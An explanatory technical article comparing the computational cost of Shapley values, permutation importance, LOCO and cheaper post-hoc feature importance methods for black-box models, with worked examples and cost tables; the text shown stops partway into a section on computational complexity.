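# The Cost of Shapley Values and Permutation Importance for Large Black-Box Models, and Cheaper Post-Hoc Alternatives

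## How importance is measured by removing features

A feature importance measure scores how much each input of a predictive model matters to the model's output or accuracy. The inputs, or features, can be the columns of a table, the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and d is their number. These scores are most useful when nobody can read the model directly. The coefficients of a linear regression already show what each column contributes, but a neural network with billions of parameters has nothing comparable. People call such a network a black box, meaning a trained predictor that one uses through its inputs and outputs, whatever its internal workings. Measures that need only those inputs and outputs are called "model-agnostic" because they work on any model.

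Local importance describes which features influenced a single prediction and by how much, such as which of a patient's test results raised the estimated risk. Global importance describes which features the model depends on across a whole dataset, such as all patients. Authors also differ over what a feature should be important for. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl, 2018) reserves "importance" for a feature's contribution to predictive performance and calls its contribution to the prediction itself an "effect". Most other authors use "importance" for both. The difference matters in practice because only measuring performance requires data with known correct answers.

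### Remove, record, summarise

Many of these measures work by removing a feature and observing what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this approach in 26 published methods and showed that three choices fully specify each one: how to remove features, which model behaviour to record, and how to summarise the results as scores. Methods with unrelated names often differ in only one of these choices. Because the choices are independent, any combination yields a working method, and Covert and colleagues combined them to develop and compare more than 60 new methods.

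Removing a feature is difficult because a model trained on d columns needs d values as input, and most models fail if one is missing. Three workarounds are common.

One way to remove a feature is to refit, which means deleting its column from the training data and training a new model without it. The new model doesn't take the feature as an input, so the analyst doesn't need to fill in replacement values.

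The analyst can instead keep the trained model and replace the feature's value with something from background data, meaning reference rows or baseline values. The simplest replacement is a constant, such as zero, the column's average or a grey pixel. A more careful version copies in values from many background rows, runs the model on each, and averages the outputs. The analyst can draw those values without regard to the remaining features (the marginal version) or only from cases consistent with them (the conditional version). The conditional version is harder because it requires estimating how the features depend on each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two versions give the same values only when the features are independent.

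Alternatively, one can shuffle the column, giving each row another row's value. This amounts to replacement with the dataset itself as the background. The column keeps the same values in the same proportions but loses its connection with the correct answers and the other columns.

Some popular techniques remove less than they appear to. Blurring part of an image, for example, leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable, so Covert and colleagues do not count it as full removal.

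### The value function and the Shapley formula

A coalition S is the subset of features that are kept when the others are removed. The value function v assigns a number v(S) to each coalition. For a local explanation, v(S) is usually the model's output for the input being explained when only the features in S are available. For a global explanation, v(S) is usually a measure of accuracy over the dataset, such as the negative average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions), so that more informative coalitions get higher values.

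The obvious way to turn v into scores is to remove each feature once from the complete set and record the drop. That takes only d removals, but it ignores what happens when features work together or stand in for each other. The Shapley value covers those cases by looking at every coalition. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players earn a joint payoff and have to divide it. Here the features are the players and v(S) is the payoff. The score of feature i is

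φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in value when i joins S. The left-hand bracket is the weight of that change, and it comes from counting orders. Casalicchio and colleagues picture the features entering a room one by one in random order. There are d! possible orders. For feature i to find exactly the coalition S in the room, the members of S must have come first, which they can do in |S|! orders, and everyone else must come after i, in (d − |S| − 1)! orders. So the weight is the share of all orders in which i walks in on S, and the Shapley value is the average difference that i makes on arrival.

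In the Shapley value, every coalition size from 0 to d − 1 receives the same total weight, 1/d, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With 20 features, there is one empty coalition but tens of thousands of coalitions of each middle size, so the empty coalition gets far more weight than any single middle-sized one.

Four axioms single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the value with all features and the value with none.
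- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes any difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

No other way of dividing v satisfies all four properties. Removing one feature at a time satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity, but not efficiency. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived the same formula from a slightly different set of properties and named its use on model predictions SHAP, for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". Their v(S) is the expected output of the original model when only the features in S are known.

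The axioms uniquely determine how to divide v among the features, but not which v to use. Two analysts who remove features differently can therefore both apply the formula correctly to the same prediction and get different scores.

### A three-feature example

The model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 outputs 3 for the input (1, 1, 1). If the baseline is zero for every feature, then v(S) is the output of f when the features in coalition S stay at 1 and the rest are set to 0. With three features there are eight coalitions.

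| Coalition S | Input given to f | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| x2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| x3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| x1, x2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| x1, x3 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| x2, x3 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| x1, x2, x3 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

For d = 3 the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each coalition of one, and 1/3 for joining the coalition of the other two. Feature x1 adds 2 wherever it arrives. Feature x2 adds nothing to the empty coalition or to x1 alone, but it adds 1 whenever x3 is already there:

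φ1 = 1/3·2 + 1/6·2 + 1/6·2 + 1/3·2 = 2

φ2 = 1/3·0 + 1/6·0 + 1/6·1 + 1/3·1 = 0.5

Feature x3 plays the same role as x2, so by symmetry φ3 = 0.5. The three scores add up to 3, as efficiency demands.

If we instead remove only x1, the output falls from 3 to 1, a drop of 2. Removing only x2 or only x3 lowers it from 3 to 2, a drop of 1. These scores of 2, 1 and 1 add up to 4, although the model's output is only 3. The product x2·x3 is worth 1 and disappears if either factor is removed, so this method credits its full value to both. Adding features one at a time to the empty coalition has the opposite fault, because neither x2 nor x3 changes the output alone and so neither gets credit for the product.

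| Summary | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Add one at a time | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The remove-one scores are still correct, since the output would drop by 1 if x2 alone went missing. But they are misleading when read as shares of a total. The effect that x2 and x3 have only together is an interaction, and in this example interactions account for the entire difference between the summaries that need few model evaluations and the one that needs many. For a model that simply added up its features, all three rows of the table would be identical.

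The Shapley values also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, 0, 1) rather than all zeros, x3 is already at its baseline value, so replacing it changes nothing. Its Shapley value drops to 0 and x2 receives the full 1 for the product, although the model, the input and the total of 3 are unchanged. Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases of this kind that an attribution means little unless its author also reports the value function and reference used to compute it.

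### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a remove-one method for whole datasets. The analyst measures the model's average loss, shuffles one column, measures again and takes the difference:

PIⱼ = E[ L(Y, f(X with column j shuffled)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

Here Y is the correct answer, L is the loss, such as squared error, and E is the average over the data. A column that the model ignores scores zero. Leo Breiman introduced the measure in 2001 for random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, and computed it tree by tree.

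In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) extended permutation importance to any fixed model and called it "model reliance". They mainly use the ratio of the loss after shuffling a feature to the loss before. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss, and 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. They also replace Breiman's single random shuffle with an average over all n(n − 1) ways of giving one row another row's value, where n is the number of rows. This removes the randomness but is slow on large datasets, so most software averages over a few shuffles instead. Casalicchio and colleagues added a local version that keeps each row's change in loss separate. Averaging these changes over all rows gives the global score.

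Suppose each of the toy model's three features is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the others, and the correct answer always equals f, so the model starts with a squared error of zero. Shuffling x1 changes its value in half the rows, and each change throws the prediction off by 2, for a squared error of 4. Averaged over all rows, this gives x1 a permutation importance of 2. Shuffling x2 also changes half the values, but a change only matters in rows where x3 is 1, so the error is 1 in a quarter of the rows and the score is 0.25. The same goes for x3. These scores are in units of squared error and have no meaningful total, so they are not directly comparable with the Shapley values above. The ratio version fails here because it would divide by zero, and Casalicchio and colleagues warn that it is already unstable when the original loss is close to zero.

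### Refitting is not re-evaluation

Refitting means training a new model without the removed features. Re-evaluation means running the same trained model on inputs whose removed features carry replacement values. The standard refitting measure is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, which Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed: fit a model, delete column j from the training data, fit again, and compare the two models' errors on new cases. As a formula,

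LOCOⱼ = E[ L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

where X₋ⱼ is the data without column j and f₋ⱼ is the model trained on it. Only the first term differs from permutation importance. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, software for computing such measures, put the contrast in terms of work: permutation importance fits one model and evaluates it twice, while LOCO fits two.

The measures also describe different things. A LOCO score depends on two models, so Fisher and colleagues argue that it does not show how much either of them relies on the feature. They call it "algorithm reliance" because the training procedure is the only thing the two models share. Someone deciding whether a hospital should keep paying for a blood test may well want a refitting measure, since a new model might get the same information from other columns. An auditor of a model already in use wants to know about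 that model rather than a retrained one.

Both ways of summarising, removing one feature at a time and averaging over coalitions, exist in both forms.

| | Re-evaluation | Refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | Permutation importance | LOCO |
| Shapley average over coalitions | SHAP, SAGE | Shapley regression values, SPVIM |

SAGE applies the Shapley formula to a fixed model's accuracy over a dataset. SPVIM also applies the formula to accuracy over a dataset, but it uses a separate model for each subset of features, as Shapley regression values did earlier for linear models.

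Some papers get the top-left and bottom-left cells wrong. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Leveraging Black-Box Models to Assess Feature Importance in Unconditional Distribution*, count retraining among the costs of both Shapley values and permutation importance, and *White-box Induction From SVM Models* (2020) states that SHAP "requires retraining the model on all feature subsets". The confusion probably began with Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper, which uses the same words to describe Shapley regression values, one of the older methods that SHAP builds on. Lundberg and Lee then explain that sampling replacement values from the training data removes the need to retrain, and they define SHAP on the original model. A simulation study, *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), likewise distinguishes SHAP and SAGE, which hold the fitted model fixed, from LOCO, which does not.

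Standard SHAP and standard permutation importance do not retrain the model under study, but both have variants that do. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes the variant of permutation importance, "permute-and-relearn", which shuffles a feature's column, trains a new model on the shuffled data and compares it with the original. Standard SHAP can still require a lot of computation because it runs the model on a number of coalitions that doubles with every added feature.

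Conditional replacement often requires training an auxiliary model of how the features depend on each other, although the black box itself stays unchanged. Analysts also sometimes repeat permutation importance over many refitted models to see how far the scores depend on the particular training sample. Burk and colleagues call the quantity estimated this way "learner importance", as opposed to the importance of a feature to one fixed model.

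### Query access and gradient access

The methods an analyst can use depend on their access to the trained model. With query access, the analyst can only run the model on any input and read the output. Outsiders who use a company's model over the internet usually have this kind of access. It is enough for every re-evaluation method above, provided the analyst also has background data and, for measures based on loss, correct answers. Refitting requires the training data, the training procedure and the computing power to run it again.

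With gradient access, one can also compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. For the toy model at (1, 1, 1) the gradient is (2, 1, 1), and one calculation gives all three numbers without removing any features. This generally requires a differentiable model and access to its internals, as with a neural network on one's own machine. It does not work for ensembles of decision trees, because their output changes in steps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Methods that follow gradients from a baseline to the input have the same requirements, while methods that sample coalitions or fit a simple model to the black box's outputs need only queries.

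## Refitting the model or shuffling its inputs

One training run usually takes far longer than one model call, but a measure's total computing time depends on how many of each it needs.

### How many training runs refitting takes

LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) trains one model on all d features and then one model with each feature left out in turn, for a total of d + 1 models. Computing Shapley values by refitting requires a model for every coalition of features, or 2^d models. The table below assumes that each training run takes one minute and that the models are trained one at a time.

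| Features | LOCO models | Time | Shapley models | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 minutes | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 21 | 21 minutes | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 30 | 31 | 31 minutes | 1.07 billion | 2,000 years |

A thousand machines would cut the two years to less than a day, but with ten more features the job would take about two years again. LOCO is manageable for most tables unless the model is slow to train. If one run takes a week, 20 refits take almost five months.

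Analysts can sometimes skip most of the refits. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* gives an example with 200 rows and 500 variables, only five of which affected the outcome. The lasso, a linear regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, kept 17 variables, so the analysis needed 17 refits rather than 500. All five real variables were among the 17, and their confidence intervals were well above zero, while the intervals for the other 12 were around zero. Skipping the rest was safe because dropping a variable that the lasso already ignores barely changes its predictions. Neural networks rarely ignore an input completely, so this shortcut doesn't carry over to them.

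### Why some analysts refit anyway

Refitting can be worth the extra computation for analysts who want to learn about the data rather than about one model. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) contrasts an engineer, who wants to know what a particular model does, with a scientist, who trains a model only to learn about a disease. If two genes carry the same information and the model uses just one of them, the other gene should score zero for the engineer, but the scientist should not rule it out for experiments.

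*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines v(S) as the best accuracy any model could reach using only the features in S, then applies the Shapley formula to v. The result, SPVIM, is a property of the population the data came from, so it shouldn't depend on which kind of model the analyst trains.

They tested this on records of 4,000 intensive-care stays, with 37 features and death in hospital as the outcome. They ran the analysis with boosted trees and again with neural networks, then compared the two feature rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.71 for SPVIM and 0.37 for SHAP averaged over patients. SHAP values from one model are therefore a poor guide to how much each feature can help predict the outcome. This doesn't prove that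 SHAP is wrong, because two models can make similar predictions from different features, and SHAP is supposed to reflect that difference.

Refitting also has trouble with correlated features. According to *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), the LOCO score is, up to scaling, a general version of R², the share of the outcome's variation that a model explains. It counts only what a feature adds to all the others. If two columns are near-copies, a model refitted without one can use the other instead, so both score close to zero. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) likewise objects that LOCO can miss the high value of a group of correlated features because it never removes them together.

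Shapley values over refitted models do remove redundant features together, but they split the credit among them. In an example by Catav and colleagues, the outcome is 1 only if f1 is 1 and at least one of f2 and f3 is 1. With mutual information (how much the features reveal about the outcome) as the value function, f1 scores 0.65, and f2 and f3 score 0.15 each. Adding three exact copies of f1 to the dataset lowers the score of f1 to 0.15 and raises f2 and f3 to 0.18 each. If a scientist suspected one biological mechanism and therefore measured four proteins driven by it, each protein would rank below less important causes.

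Catav and colleagues propose scoring each feature by the largest gain it makes when joining any coalition of other features. Adding copies of features doesn't change the scores, but they no longer add up to the total, and finding the largest gain can again require checking every coalition.

### Refitting only some coalitions

Williamson and Feng sample coalitions to avoid fitting 2^d models. Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted regression in which each coalition is a data point, its value v(S) is the outcome, and the inputs are indicators for the features it contains. Williamson and Feng draw coalitions at random in proportion to their weights, train a model for each distinct coalition drawn, and solve the regression using only those coalitions. The weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. There are few of these, so many draws are repeats, which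 need no new training.

Williamson and Feng also worked out how many draws are enough. The estimate has one error from having a limited number of rows and another from leaving coalitions out. Training more models shrinks only the second error, so there is little point in pushing it far below the first. They prove that a number of draws proportional to the number of rows, rather than to 2^d, keeps the two errors at a similar size.

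In the hospital example, a full calculation would have required training 2^37 (about 137 billion) models. Williamson and Feng trained models for 119 distinct coalitions, which took two hours for each of the two analyses. Kernel SHAP, a sampling method that only re-runs the trained model, took about 20 hours on the same data. Refitting was faster here because models train quickly on small tables, while Kernel SHAP has to be run separately for each patient. But the confidence intervals around the SPVIM scores were wide, so the order of closely ranked features remained uncertain.

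Random draws take no account of the results so far. Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleIG*, choose each coalition in light of earlier ones. Their method works in a loop:

1. Evaluate a small starting set of d + 1 coalitions.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the value of every coalition not yet tried and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar values, and it learns how much each feature matters to that similarity.
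3. For each candidate coalition, calculate how much knowing its value would reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This is its expected information gain.
4. Evaluate the best candidate, update the Gaussian process and repeat.

The calculation in step 3 would normally involve all 2^d coalitions, but Rundel and colleagues found a formula whose running time grows only with the fourth power of d. They compared the method with four established estimators on 15 tasks, allowing at most 512 evaluations per task. It had the lowest error overall, and in most tasks it beat the other four at every evaluation budget. It also generally beat versions of itself that used the same Gaussian process but chose coalitions more simply, so the selection rule accounts for a good part of the gain.

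The evidence for feature importance by refitting is narrow because those three tasks had only 8 or 10 features. That gives 256 or 1,024 coalitions, so the full budget covered at least half of them. The tasks with 60 to 101 features involved explaining single predictions of a fixed model, without refitting it.

Choosing which coalition to evaluate next also takes time. Updating the Gaussian process took up to two minutes per step with up to 16 features, and up to 25 minutes with around 100. With 16 features and one-minute training runs, 512 evaluations would take 8.5 hours of training and up to 17 hours of choosing coalitions. That is far less than the 45 days needed for all 65,536 coalitions, but simple random sampling could train about three times as many models in the same time. The method makes most sense when one training run takes hours.

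### Updating the trained network instead of retraining it

The other way to save is to make each refit cheaper. A network trained without one feature usually ends up similar to the network trained with it, so starting from scratch wastes effort. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, estimate the difference between the two directly. Their method, Lazy-VI, sets feature j to its average in every training row and runs the trained network h on the result. It then looks for the small change ω in the network's parameters that best corrects the errors:

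Δθⱼ = the ω that minimises (1/n) Σ [ Yᵢ − h(Xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) − ω · ∇h(Xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) ]² + λ‖ω‖²

Here Xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is row i with feature j set to its average, and ∇h is the gradient of the output with respect to the network's parameters rather than its inputs. The gradient approximates how a small change in each parameter would affect the output, so retraining becomes a linear regression that can be solved directly. The penalty λ keeps the change small enough for this approximation to hold. Adding Δθⱼ to the parameters approximates the refitted network, and the analyst computes the LOCO score from it as usual.

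On simulated data with 1,000 rows and four features, Lazy-VI took 0.6 seconds on average and retraining took 7.5, with similar accuracy. The speedup was smaller on a climate problem with 220 ocean temperatures as inputs, where Lazy-VI took 1.8 seconds and retraining took 3.2. In a preliminary test on Shapley values over refitted models, Lazy-VI was about five times faster than retraining. The number of coalitions stays the same, so a fivefold speedup would still leave almost five months of the two years needed for 20 features.

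Lazy-VI needs the training data and the network's parameters, so someone who can only query the model can't use it. The proof of its accuracy assumes a very wide network, but Gao and colleagues mostly tested small ones with two or three layers. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) extends the method to yes-or-no outcomes and again gets scores close to those from retraining, but warns about large samples. The calculation uses a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, so 100,000 examples require 10 billion numbers, or 80 gigabytes at standard precision.

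A simpler alternative is to continue ordinary training from the existing parameters and stop early. Gao and colleagues tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. A single training step gave almost exactly the same accuracy as full retraining, in a fifth of the time. They have no proof that the method works in general, but it does not need the large matrix and suits more complicated networks.

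### Models that need no training run

Some recent models can be refitted without any training. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on many synthetic tables. An analyst gives it a table of labelled and unlabelled rows, and it predicts the missing labels without changing its parameters, a process called in-context learning. To refit without a column, the analyst passes in the table without that column.

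Rundel and colleagues list TabPFN among the tasks that need "full model retrainings". That fairly describes what the scores mean, since each coalition gets predictions based only on its own columns. But it is misleading about the computation required, because each "retraining" is one pass through an existing network. The pass is slower than an ordinary model call because the network has to process the labelled table again.

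If one pass takes a second, LOCO on 500 columns takes about eight minutes. Shapley values over all coalitions of 20 columns take 12 days, and with 30 columns they take 34 years. In-context models make LOCO fast but extend exact Shapley values to only a few more features. The scores describe what TabPFN can learn from each set of columns, so they may not help an analyst who has to explain a different model already in use.

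### What permutation importance costs

Permutation importance needs no training. Each shuffle of a column takes n model calls, one for every row. One shuffle can be unusually lucky or unlucky, so analysts average over K of them. Doing this for every feature takes

d × K × n model calls,

plus n calls for the original data. With 500 features, 10 shuffles and 1,000 rows, that is 500 × 10 × 1,000 = 5 million calls, plus 1,000.

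The number of calls is linear in d, so doubling the number of features doubles the calls, whereas it squares the number of coalitions for exact Shapley values. A model that handles 10,000 rows a second, which is easy for most models of tabular data, finishes 5 million calls in about eight minutes.

The number of calls becomes a problem when each call is slow or costs money. At one second per call, the same analysis takes 58 days, and at a tenth of a cent per call it costs $5,000. Using 2 shuffles and 200 rows would reduce the total to 200,000 calls, but the scores would be noisier. Using more calls is rarely practical. The version by Fisher and colleagues, which gives each row every other row's value, needs n(n − 1) calls per feature, or about 500 million in total in this example.

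Shuffling is faster than LOCO whenever one training run takes longer than K × n model calls, or 10,000 here. This is almost always true for neural networks, since training passes over the data many times. For a linear regression or a small random forest, retraining can be faster.

### Shuffled rows that could not exist

Shuffling takes little compute, but it can create impossible combinations of values. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a table records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them are unreliable, yet they count towards the importance score. The same thing can happen with any method that replaces values without regard to the remaining features, including the marginal version of SHAP.

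Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on simulated data with ten features and 2,000 rows. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features, so they knew the correct order of importance. Features x1 to x5 each had a weight of 1. When the features were independent, these five ranked equally in random forests and neural networks. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, they ranked above x3, x4 and x5 in both kinds of model, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. With linear regression, the order was correct with or without the correlation.

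The difference comes from how each model predicts far from its training data. A linear regression continues in a straight line, which was right in this simulation. A decision tree can only average the training rows that share a branch with the new row. If x1 and x2 always rise and fall together, a row with a high x1 and a low x2 has no close neighbours, and the tree may group it with rows where both are high or both are low. The prediction then jumps when x2 changes, even if x2 has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks have a different problem. When they are trained repeatedly on similar data, their predictions agree where there are data and vary widely elsewhere.

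In *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) prove for linear models that an irrelevant but correlated feature can keep a non-zero permutation importance no matter how many test rows the analyst adds, as long as the training set stays the same. Small errors in the fitted coefficients of correlated features normally offset each other, but they no longer do when one of the features is shuffled.

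The effect can also change practical decisions. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest on hourly records from a bike-sharing scheme, and standard permutation importance ranked temperature among the important features. When they retrained the forest after shuffling, temperature was quite unimportant. Someone using the first ranking to choose inputs might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which mattered more in the second ranking.

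### Shuffling only what the other features cannot predict

The usual fix is conditional permutation, which aims to keep each changed value consistent with the rest of its row. One method trains a small auxiliary model to predict feature j from all the other features, then subtracts its predictions from the real values. This leaves residuals, the part of feature j that the other features can't explain. The method shuffles only these residuals and adds them back to the predictions. Unrealistic rows become less common but are still possible, since a man could receive a pregnant woman's residual. Chamma and colleagues also describe a version that draws the new value from rows that share a branch with the original row in the trees of a random forest. If the trees separate men from women, a man can only receive another man's value.

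A linear model shows how this changes the scores. Gao and colleagues simulate an outcome of 1.5·X1 + 1.2·X2 + X3 plus noise, where each feature has a variance of 1 and X1 and X2 have correlation ρ. Formulas from their paper and from Hooker and Mentch give these scores for X1, measured in squared error:

| Measure for X1 | Formula | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace by the average | 1.5² | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
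| Permutation | 2 · 1.5² | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Conditional permutation | 2 · 1.5² · (1 − ρ²) | 4.50 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| LOCO | 1.5² · (1 − ρ²) | 2.25 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The factor of 2 appears because a shuffled value varies as much as the original one, whereas an average doesn't vary. Apart from that factor, conditional permutation and LOCO agree, even though conditional permutation never retrains the main model.

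Ordinary permutation gives a different result here even though the linear model makes no bad guesses. It measures how strongly the model responds to X1, while the other two methods measure what X1 adds to the remaining features. Ordinary permutation therefore gives high scores to correlated features for two separate reasons. The first is an error caused by the model's guesses about impossible rows. The second is that it measures the model's response to a feature instead of what the feature adds, and an engineer may well prefer that measure.

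Conditional permutation needs an auxiliary model for each feature in addition to the d × K × n calls. Hooker and Mentch put this requirement in the title when they revised their paper with Siyu Zhou, using the phrase "There Is No Free Variable Importance". But the auxiliary models can be much smaller than the main one. In CPI-DNN, for example, Chamma and colleagues use a deep neural network for the predictions and random forests as the auxiliary models.

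One experiment compared CPI-DNN with LOCO on simulated data with 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.8 between related features. Both methods used the same kind of network. Both were good at ranking relevant features above irrelevant ones, and both kept the rate of false positives (irrelevant features that pass the significance test) at the intended 5%. CPI-DNN was much faster because LOCO had to retrain the network for every feature.

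CPI-DNN's speed advantage depends on the main model being slow to train. In a wider comparison, also with 50 features, LOCO with a random forest ran faster than CPI-DNN but found fewer of the relevant features. The computation CPI-DNN needs also grows with the square of the number of features, since every feature needs an auxiliary model that takes all the others as inputs. With thousands of columns, these auxiliary models can become the largest part of the computation.

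The same comparison tested methods that need less computation. Ordinary permutation with a neural network ranked features about as well as CPI-DNN, but it produced too many false positives when features were correlated. Lazy-VI came close in ranking and was also unreliable on false positives. These two methods may therefore be adequate for a rough order of importance, but not for claiming that a feature matters at all.

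On real data, the repair shortened the list of important inputs. Chamma and colleagues predicted the age of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study, from brain scans and social information. Ordinary permutation marked 66 brain measurements as important, and CPI-DNN rejected 16 of them. Nobody knows the correct list, but the theory predicts fewer findings among related brain measurements.

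Other repairs replace the shuffled column with a "knockoff", a synthetic column that has the same relationships with the other features. Chamma and colleagues caution that even slightly unrealistic knockoffs can cause large errors. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues propose a version of knockoffs and a conditional form of Fisher and colleagues' model reliance measure, which originally relied on unrestricted shuffling. They report that their methods reduce or eliminate predictions on unrealistic rows.

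### Shuffling features in groups

Like LOCO, conditional permutation gives two near-copies scores close to zero, as the last column of the table shows. Chamma and colleagues note that this follows from the definition, so a better algorithm can't fix it. Removing the copies together does fix it. In the linear example with ρ = 0.9, the LOCO scores are 0.43 for X1 and 0.27 for X2, but dropping both raises the squared error by 6.93. Hooker and Mentch stress that no combination of single-feature scores reveals this joint effect.

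To shuffle a group, the analyst moves its columns as a block, so that each row receives all the group's values from one other row. This keeps combinations within the group realistic, but combinations across groups can still be unrealistic. For example, if sex and pregnancy form one group and age is outside it, the shuffled data can still contain a pregnant 80-year-old. Groups work best when the features in each group, such as all the measurements from one medical device, are closely related to each other and only loosely related to features in other groups.

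Grouping features also reduces computation. With 500 features in 25 groups, shuffling each group 10 times over 1,000 rows takes 250,000 model calls instead of 5 million. The reduction is far greater for refitted Shapley values, where putting 20 features into five groups of four cuts the number of models from more than a million to 32.

But a group score doesn't show which members matter, or whether they work separately or only in combination. Members can also cancel each other out. For models that add up a separate curve for each feature, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, score a group by adding its members' contributions to each prediction and averaging the absolute value of that sum across predictions. This takes neither shuffling nor retraining. In one simulation, two strongly correlated features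 pushed the prediction in opposite directions, and the pair scored lower than either feature alone. Bosschieter and colleagues give age and medication as a realistic case, because older patients have a higher risk but also tend to take more of the medicine that lowers it.

Shuffling can produce the same result. If the outcome is X1 − X2 and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, shuffling either one alone raises the squared error by 2, but shuffling them as a pair raises it by only 0.4. The pair's low score is accurate because the difference between the features varies little from row to row, but it doesn't mean that the model ignores them.

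A natural shortcut is to score the groups first and then score single features only within the important groups. With 25 groups of 20 features, and three important groups, the two rounds take 850,000 calls instead of 5 million. The shortcut fails if the first round discards a group because its features' effects cancel out.

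## Why exact Shapley values need exponentially many model calls

An analyst who keeps the trained model fixed doesn't pay for any training runs, but the Shapley formula still needs a value for every coalition of features. The total cost is a product:

explained inputs × coalitions × background rows × cost of one model call

The analyst chooses how many inputs to explain and how many background rows to use, and the model and hardware determine how long each call takes. As the number of features d grows, the number of coalitions, 2^d, soon outweighs these three factors.

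### Counting the calls

With 20 features there are 1,048,576 coalitions. Each coalition requires one model call per background row, so explaining one prediction with 100 background rows takes about 105 million calls. These calls are enough to compute all 20 features' scores, because every score uses the same coalition values.

| Features | Coalitions | Calls for one prediction | Time at 10,000 calls a second |
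|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 105 million | 3 hours |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 124 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^32 | 4 × 10^20 years |

Explaining 1,000 predictions instead of one multiplies the time in each row by 1,000. Replacing the 100 background rows with a single baseline divides it by 100, so 20 features would take under two minutes. But this changes the value function, and the saving is too small to make 100 features feasible. On faster hardware that makes 10 million calls a second, 30 features would take three hours, but 100 features would still take 4 × 10^17 years. Even small inputs can have 100 features, such as a short paragraph with each word as a feature or an image divided into a 10-by-10 grid of patches.

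When each call costs money, exact computation becomes impractical with fewer features. At a tenth of a cent per call, one exact explanation with 20 features and 100 background rows costs about $105,000.

### Why no coalition can be skipped

An analyst who can only query the model cannot compute exact Shapley values with fewer calls. Suppose the analyst has evaluated every coalition except one. The analyst can't infer its value from the others, and the Shapley formula gives every coalition some weight in every feature's score. Two models that agree on all the other coalitions but differ on this one therefore have different Shapley values, so the analyst has to make the last call to know which scores are right.

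However, the last call hardly changes the answer. With 20 features, raising the value of one ten-feature coalition by 1 raises the scores of its ten members by 1/1,847,560 and lowers the other ten scores by the same amount. If the model outputs a probability, skipping that coalition can't shift any score by more than about half a millionth. Most of the calls needed for an exact answer make corrections of this size, although a million of them together can still matter.

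An exact method that makes fewer calls must use information about the model's structure, such as the tests in a decision tree or the weights of a network. Even with this information, faster exact methods exist only for some kinds of model.

### Which models have a shortcut

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as d³. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. One such puzzle is to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Checking a split takes only addition, but nobody has found a method that is fast on every list, and most researchers believe none exists. #P-hard ("sharp P-hard") problems are at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such a puzzle,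 which researchers generally consider harder than finding one.

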